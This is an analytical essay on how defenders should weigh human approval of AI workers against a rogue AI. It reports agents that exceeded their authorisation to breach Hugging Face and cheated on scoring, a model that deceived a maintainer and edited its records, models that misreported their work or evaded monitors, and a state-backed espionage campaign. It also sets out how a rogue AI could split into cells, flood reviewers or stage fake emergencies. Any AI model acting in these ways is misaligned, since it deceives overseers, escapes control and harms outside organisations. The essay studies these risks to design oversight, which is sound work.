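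Although no human had to approve anything, the agents set up their own approvals. They named owners for shared tools and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other. One agent wanted to replace a file that belonged to another, so it announced a countdown and went ahead when it received no objection. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier proposal, and nobody answered in time.

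These checks took up labour, but the group could add a checker by running another copy. Legitimate actors could do the same if they trusted AI reviewers enough. The rogue AI's advantage is therefore partly that it will accept AI approval that legitimate actors would consider too risky.

The agents' conflicting aims caused surprisingly little trouble. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, occasionally under pressure. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. One agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

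Other groups of agents may not work together as harmoniously. Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. They also adopted each other's goals too readily. When one agent paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, another told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. A group this trusting could follow a bad instruction from a confused member or an impostor. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

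### How much effort they wasted

The agents carried out the attack to improve their scores, but OpenAI says that all their extra work did nothing to improve them. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers to their tasks by cheating. They had read in a public paper that the scoring program would also check how they found the answers, but OpenAI's version did not. Hundreds of agents acted on this false assumption for days, though a person who knew the scoring system could have corrected it in a sentence.

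However, the attack was very effective as an intrusion. In under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to holding administrator-level access in several groups of servers. A break-in attempt usually works or fails at once, so agents could test each other's discoveries by repeating them. They could not test their theory about the scoring program this way, because an agent stopped running when it submitted its answer. A rogue AI may therefore waste little effort on technical work that gives quick results, but a great deal on plans that take months to prove wrong.

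The agents also got in each other's way. One ran an automatic job that blocked another group's work and ignored requests to pause. Another volunteered for an experiment that seems to have permanently ended its run. OpenAI also reports various failed break-in attempts. But a failed attempt is not always wasted, since attackers expect to make many attempts before one succeeds.

None of this gives a value for *s*. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, so the loss of one half in the running example is only an illustration.

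Losing computers clearly damaged the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably ended them. Activity had dropped sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The stoppage may have slowed the attack more than any decision by a defender did.

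### How people responded

The dates in this timeline come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One leaves the first note asking other agents for help | |
| Late May | Some reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | They probe OpenAI's research network | Responders investigate an alert but advise that the test need not stop |
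| 4–7 July | They overload the service that carries their messages | OpenAI takes it offline, repairs it and restarts its tests |
| 8 July | They set up a new message board | |
| 11 July | They run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers | |
| 13 July | The remaining agents lose access | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | They gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
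| 20 July | | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 23 July | | OpenAI reports the research model's family shut down, but finds one more version running on 29 July |

Hugging Face contained the attack within about two days of the first commands on its servers, but nobody identified the attacker for nine days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face could contain the attack without knowing this because it only had to protect its own systems. But only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and it didn't know until 20 July that they were the attackers.

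A shortage of reviewers does not explain the missed chance to stop the test in June. The people who investigated the alert of 27 June found that agents were using a shared service as a message board and a route into the network, but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. More staff would have helped only if one of them had judged the evidence differently or passed it to someone who could stop the test.

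Staffing may have mattered more at Hugging Face, where the agents did most of their damage over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company afterwards improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

People could not have answered the agents action by action. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July alone. Approving a separate response to each, at three minutes per review and 70% utilisation, would have required about 23 reviewers on duty around the clock. But Hugging Face ended the attack by closing the flaws, replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding affected machines, each of which blocked many actions at once.

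AI did much of the defensive work that needed no approval. It helped detect the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which Hugging Face says would usually take days. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. A supplier's safety rules, as well as a shortage of reviewers, can therefore limit how much AI labour a legitimate actor can use.

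### What the case cannot show

A rogue AI in the wild would have to find and pay for its own computers and avoid the people hunting for it. OpenAI supplied these agents with their computers. The agents often tried to get around automatic security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from humans. The attack is therefore almost no evidence of how much hiding would hinder a rogue AI.

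In other ways a rogue AI might do better. It could plan its communications and division of labour in advance, while these agents started out isolated and had to improvise. Their budgets were also limited, and their goal was to pass a test rather than to survive or spread. It is hard to say whether a rogue AI would waste a larger or smaller share of its labour than they did.

The evidence has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much to read in six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information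 from the report.

### An attack with humans in charge

Attackers also sometimes have people approve an AI's key decisions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. They approved the move from scouting targets to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the choice of what data to take.

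The human decisions in GTG-1002 were too few to limit it much. If each of the 30 targets needed five decisions, the group would have made 150. At ten minutes each, those would take 25 hours, which one person could work in a week. A company defending itself may need more approvals because it has customers to protect and can be sued. Spies who crash a victim's server may lose their access, but they do not have to compensate anyone.

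People also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. GTG-1002's operators could throw out false findings before acting on them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had only each other to check their work, which was enough for testing a break-in but not for correcting their theory about the scoring program.

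Anthropic's account describes attackers who used the company's own product, and it does not show how much the human decisions improved the results. But it suggests that a human-run operation can get most of the benefit of AI labour with very little review if its managers care about only a few decisions.

### Whether a larger population is easier to find

A rogue AI that runs more workers needs more processors, electricity and money, and each worker is another chance to make a revealing mistake. Suppose that on any day each worker has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the whole operation. With *R* workers, the chance of exposure within *D* days is:

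chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(RD)

Over 30 days, the chance of detection is about 3% for a rogue AI with 1,000 workers, 45% with 20,000 and 95% with 100,000. On these assumptions, a rogue AI that grew to match the 140,000 workers that legitimate actors can use would probably be detected.

The events before the Hugging Face attack support the idea that scale attracts attention. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of OpenAI's software service made it fail, which led to a security investigation, but this stopped them only briefly. OpenAI's repairs erased the agents' message board, but the people leading the response did not understand its purpose. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

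A rogue AI could also limit the damage from exposure by splitting up. If 20,000 workers form 200 cells of 100, the chance that defenders find at least one cell within 30 days is still 45%, but each discovery removes only 0.5% of the workforce. Cells could rent computers from different small suppliers, some of which ask few questions about who their customers are. Investigating every suspicious customer would take human staff, so a larger rogue population could use up more of the defenders' review capacity.

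Isolated cells cannot pool their discoveries as the agents on the message board did. The cells would also not be fully independent, because copies of the same AI tend to make the same choices. Once defenders have found one cell, they may know what to look for in the other 199.

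## When defenders should act without human approval

In the running example, 860,000 of the million AI workers are idle because no reviewer is free to approve their work. Where the law does not require that approval, management could stop requiring it at any time. Whether it should do so depends on how much is lost by waiting and how much harm the AI workers might do without review.

### Comparing delay with harm

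Take a single action that would otherwise wait for a reviewer. Let *v* be the value lost by waiting, with *p* and *L* again the chance that the action is harmful and the loss if it is. Acting at once pays when:

v > p L

Suppose that waiting for approval costs $1,000 and that one in 10,000 actions taken without approval is harmful. If a harmful action would cost $5 million, the expected harm is $500, so the organisation should act. If it would cost $50 million, the expected harm is $5,000, so the organisation should wait. Acting and waiting have the same expected cost when a harmful action would cost $10 million.

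This comparison assumes that the reviewer would stop every harmful action. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *d* of them, review prevents *d p L* of expected harm. At a catch rate of 90%, reviewing the $50 million action prevents $4,500 of expected harm, more than the $1,000 that the delay costs, so waiting is still right. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among Claude Code's testers, review prevents only $680, so the approval step loses money and the company should find better reviewers.

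The cost of waiting also depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose delay costs $100 a minute. If reviewers are busy 70% of the time, a request waits seven minutes and takes three to review, so *v* is $1,000. If they are busy 95% of the time, the total rises to an hour and *v* to $6,000, which is enough to justify taking even the $50 million action without approval. A shortage of reviewers therefore strengthens the case for acting without approval. A rogue AI could exploit this by flooding a defender with false alarms until the defender's managers stopped requiring approval.

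The result depends heavily on *p*. If one action in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, the $5 million action would have an expected harm of $5,000 and should also wait for human approval.

### When harms arrive together

Suppose the organisation takes 10,000 of the actions in which a mistake would cause $5 million in harm, all without approval. It avoids $10 million in delay costs and expects $5 million in harm. If the mistakes are independent, it will probably make at most two, and the chance of five or more is below half a percent. A large company could treat the losses as a running cost.

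If all the AI workers are copies of one system, they may share a flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 10,000 actions are harmful, and otherwise none are. The expected harm is still $5 million, so the rule gives the same answer. But the possible loss is now $50 billion, which would bankrupt nearly any company. The total loss could also exceed the sum of the separate losses. When one hospital's network fails, ambulances can go to the next hospital, but not if every hospital in the region uses the same AI workers and all their networks fail together.

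A hidden aim is worse than a flaw because the workers would keep acting after the first harm. If legitimate actors waived approval for the 860,000 idle workers and those workers turned on them, the number of hostile workers would grow from 20,000 to 880,000, and the legitimate actors would have only 140,000 left. Their advantage of 7 to 1 would become a disadvantage of about 6 to 1. The remaining 140,000 would probably be copies of the same system, and only their reviewers would restrain them.

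The decision to put all the workers to use therefore needs a separate calculation. Suppose that legitimate actors have a 10% chance of losing to the rogue AI with a 7 to 1 advantage, and a 4% chance with 50 to 1. If *q* is the chance that their own unapproved workers turn on them, and this means defeat, waiving approval helps only when:

q + (1 − q) × 4% < 10%

That requires *q* to be below about 6%. Nobody knows the real value of any of these numbers. A long record of harmless actions is evidence that *p* is low, but much weaker evidence about *q*.

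### Evidence from 2026

In several tests in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Across ten of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

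In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

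AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were acting in the real world.

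The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. So AI workers can fail together even when their operator starts them separately.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a much lower rate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Its prompt had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. The models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

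The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet was not real. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it realised it had broken into somebody else's computer. Anthropic warns against reading much into the differences because these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

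In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it had become better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Defenders also want AI workers that push through obstacles, so they face the same trade-off.

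No rate is public for GPT-6.1 Astra, but figures are available for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports results from AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. The table compares these results with the earlier tests.

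| Test | Model | Share of runs with an unsanctioned attack or similar action |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, real internet | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI, real internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| AISI, real internet | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
| Anthropic's review | Various Claude models | 6 of 141,006 (0.004%) |
| AISI, simulated attack | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| AISI, simulated attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
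| AISI, simulated attack | GPT-5.5 (fewer tests) | 0% |

The overall rate in AISI's internet test, 8% of runs, is almost 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. Much of that difference must come from the tests themselves. AISI gave every agent an open connection and a very hard task, while many of the runs that Anthropic reviewed may have offered no real route to the internet.

None of these figures can serve as *p* in the waiver rule, because they count runs, and a run can contain many actions. If each of AISI's runs had contained 1,000 actions, 19 unsanctioned actions would be about one in 6,400, but the 1,000 is a guess. The testers had also removed safeguards that ordinary users have and asked the models to attack something.

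Misbehaviour rates from ordinary work may be a poor guide to how a model will behave in an emergency. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulated attacks, Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as Sol. A defender who compared the two models on everyday programming would choose Astra, and might then use it against a rogue AI. In that emergency, the tasks are hard, the network is open and staff may have relaxed the filters so that the model will handle attack code. Those conditions are closer to AISI's tests than to ordinary programming.

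### Why one actor may gain by waiving approval

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why organisations might use AI labour that nobody has checked even when this does more harm than good overall. Their working paper compares two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show / expert's experience

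An organisation automates a task when that costs less than paying a person to do it, but checks the result only when checking costs less than the organisation is willing to spend. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of checking it. The share of tasks that AI can do cheaply therefore tends to grow faster than the share that people can afford to check.

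The time it takes for a mistake to show matters because someone is responsible for undiscovered errors. If an AI worker wrongly isolates a laptop, its owner complains within minutes. If it introduces a fault into a power station's emergency controls, the fault might stay hidden until the next storm. In the model, the change to the emergency controls costs far more to verify than the laptop's isolation, even if a reviewer spends an hour on each.

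The cost of verification can also rise. Experts gain experience by doing routine work, and AI takes that work away from beginners. In the simplest version of the model, halving people's practice eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of verification at a given wage. Simulated practice can make up for this, but it also costs money.

An unchecked action can benefit one organisation while harming others. Taking the $50 million action without approval saves the company $1,000 but creates $5,000 of expected harm. If customers and other outsiders would bear 90% of that harm, the company's share is $500, so it gains $500 by acting while everyone else loses $4,500. Waiting would be cheaper for the company only if it bore more than 20% of the harm. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which make firms pay for more of the harm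 and so encourage them to spend more on verification.

They measure the total harm from unchecked work as:

harmful AI labour = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share verified) × AI labour

Alignment here is a number from zero to one that measures how closely the AI's work matches what people want. If it is 0.99 and legitimate actors use all million workers but verify only 140,000, the harmful labour is 0.01 × 0.86 × 1,000,000, or the work of 8,600 AI workers. The paper suggests capping harmful labour and restricting deployment to stay under the cap. A cap of 1,000 workers would allow 100,000 unverified workers on top of the 140,000 verified ones, giving legitimate actors a 12 to 1 advantage over the rogue AI.

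Such a limit is a sensible compromise if the harm is spread thinly across many tasks. It gives little protection against a hidden aim, because an average alignment of 0.99 could mean either that each worker gets 1% of its work wrong or that there is a 1% chance that all of them act against their operators.

Catalini and colleagues have not calibrated their model on data, and the paths in their charts are illustrative. They also assume that shared errors make matters much worse when AI checks AI, which is a stronger claim than the experiments on AI judges support. The model gives a good reason to expect too little checking, but it can't be used to estimate how large the shortfall will be or how soon it will become dangerous.

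### Whether waiting would lose the contest

Supporters of waiving approval early can point out that a rogue AI doesn't wait for permission, and that an intruder may spread through a network before a busy reviewer opens the request. Waiving approval before a crisis would also expose faults while the stakes are low, and let staff practise supervising AI workers that act on their own.

The harm from a delay depends on how fast the rogue AI is growing. If its workforce grows 4.6-fold a year, as in the earlier example, it grows by only 0.4% in a day, and a day's wait for approval hardly matters. If it is spreading like a computer worm and doubling daily, in less than three days its workforce will grow from 20,000 to more than the 140,000 workers that legitimate actors can use. Speed is therefore a much stronger reason to act without approval in an outbreak than in a long competition.

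In a long competition, the better argument for waiving human approval is that review capacity is limited. Legitimate actors who kept requiring approval without hiring more reviewers would eventually lose their lead.

Waiving human approval saves time only where approval causes the delay, and waiting for approval is not the main reason companies are slow to install patches. Sometimes a few broad decisions are enough, as they were for Hugging Face, and a defender who can win with 20 approvals has little reason to let a million actions go ahead without approval.

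### Approval as protection against one's own AI

The argument for keeping human approval is that it may be the only barrier between a defender's AI workers and a disaster. In AISI's most serious incident, a maintainer of the project that the agent was attacking stopped the malicious code by refusing it. Nobody at AISI had to approve the agent's actions, and an approval step there might have prevented the attack. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

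Even poor reviewers may be useful against a coordinated betrayal, because the AI workers would need many approvals to carry it out. If reviewers refuse 13.6% of harmful requests and the workers need 20 requests approved, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.864^20, or about 95%. At the 5% refusal rate that Anthropic found late in testers' sessions, it is still 64%. A refusal helps only if the reviewer reports the request and somebody stops the other workers. The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of refusal, but a capable AI could learn which reviewers to approach and which wordings to use.

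Monitoring could replace some approvals, but it has weaknesses. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A million AI workers that each acted once an hour would take about 2.5 million actions in that time. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to do so in tests.

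Requiring human approval for every action takes a lot of reviewers' time, and most actions could not help create a second rogue AI. A bank could let its AI workers reset passwords freely but require a person to approve any request for more computers, wider access, copies of the AI system or changes to how it is monitored. Ranking requests by expected loss would probably put many of these too low, because each looks like routine administration. A defender worried that its AI workers have hidden aims should require approval for these requests anyway.

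### Emergency powers fixed in advance

An organisation could also keep approval in normal times and decide beforehand what its AI workers may do without it in an emergency. The electricity company might adopt a rule like this:

- **Trigger.** The manager on duty confirms that an intruder is in the network.
- **Scope.** AI workers may isolate up to 200 office machines. They may not touch substation controls, start more AI workers or alter their own monitoring.
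- **Expiry.** The powers end after four hours unless a second manager renews them.
- **Audit.** People who did not take part review the actions within a week.

If wrongly isolating an office machine costs $500, the 200 isolations can cost at most $100,000, even if all of them are mistakes. Unlike the waiver rule, the cap deals with shared flaws, because the company only has to be able to afford the worst case and does not need to know *p* or whether the mistakes are independent.

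The cap does little if the AI workers can ignore it. In some of AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra kept attacking after it had been told that anything not listed was out of scope. The company therefore needs separate software to count the isolations and cancel the workers' access after four hours.

Fake emergencies are another danger. A rogue AI could stage a small intrusion to get the company to switch off human approvals. If AI workers write the alerts, a faulty or disloyal one could also invent an attack. The manager should have some evidence that did not pass through the AI workers, such as a phone call to the people whose machines have stopped working.

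Governments' long experience with emergency powers gives mixed support for expiry dates. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations last at most 30 days, and they lapse sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades. If a rogue AI survived for months, managers would have a similar reason to keep extending the AI workers' powers, and each extension would seem reasonable at the time.

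Later audits can find incidents quickly, but only once someone starts them. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents within a day of starting its review. However, it started the review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and the earliest of the three dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Auditors also need records that the AI workers cannot change, because Mythos 5 edited its activity and GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its work.

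An audit cannot undo the damage from a mistaken action, so emergency powers suit an action that the organisation can reverse or that would do tolerable harm if it turned out to be wrong. They are poorly suited to cases where the only effective response is drastic, such as shutting down a region's power supply. In those cases, the organisation could prepare the evidence and the order in advance and keep someone on duty at all hours to sign it.

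### When rivals have already waived approval

A company may want to keep human approval but find that its competitors have dropped it. If a hosting company takes half an hour to isolate infected servers and a rival takes seconds, customers will see the difference every month. They will see the benefit of approval only if the rival's AI workers cause a disaster, which may never happen.

Catalini and colleagues describe competition between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability growth, each country does better by cutting it whatever the other does, and both end up doing the minimum. But their security formula contains no term for harm from a country's own AI, so the race to cut safety follows directly from how they define security. A government that feared a second rogue AI would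 have a reason to keep requiring human approval even if its rival did not.

Rivals' choices can still change the calculation. Suppose a rival's head start raises the chance of losing when approval is required from 10%, as in the earlier example, to 20%. Waiving approval would then help if *q* was below about 17%, rather than 6%. But this calculation assumes that falling behind the rival is as bad as being defeated by a rogue AI. That is plainly wrong for two hosting companies, though it might be closer to the truth for two hostile armies.

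Companies sometimes accept a delay that their rivals refuse. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer, restarting a major one on 28 August under stricter safety requirements. This is only modest evidence against the race, because OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, and a few weeks' delay in training is less serious than losing control of a network during an attack.

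Human approval can become more valuable when a company's rivals waive it. If most companies let copies of the same few AI systems act without approval, a shared flaw or hidden aim could disable them all at once, and companies that had kept their reviewers might be the only ones still able to respond. Everyone would benefit from having such companies, but only those companies would have slower service. A government that wanted some companies to keep their reviewers would probably have to pay those companies or require approval by law.
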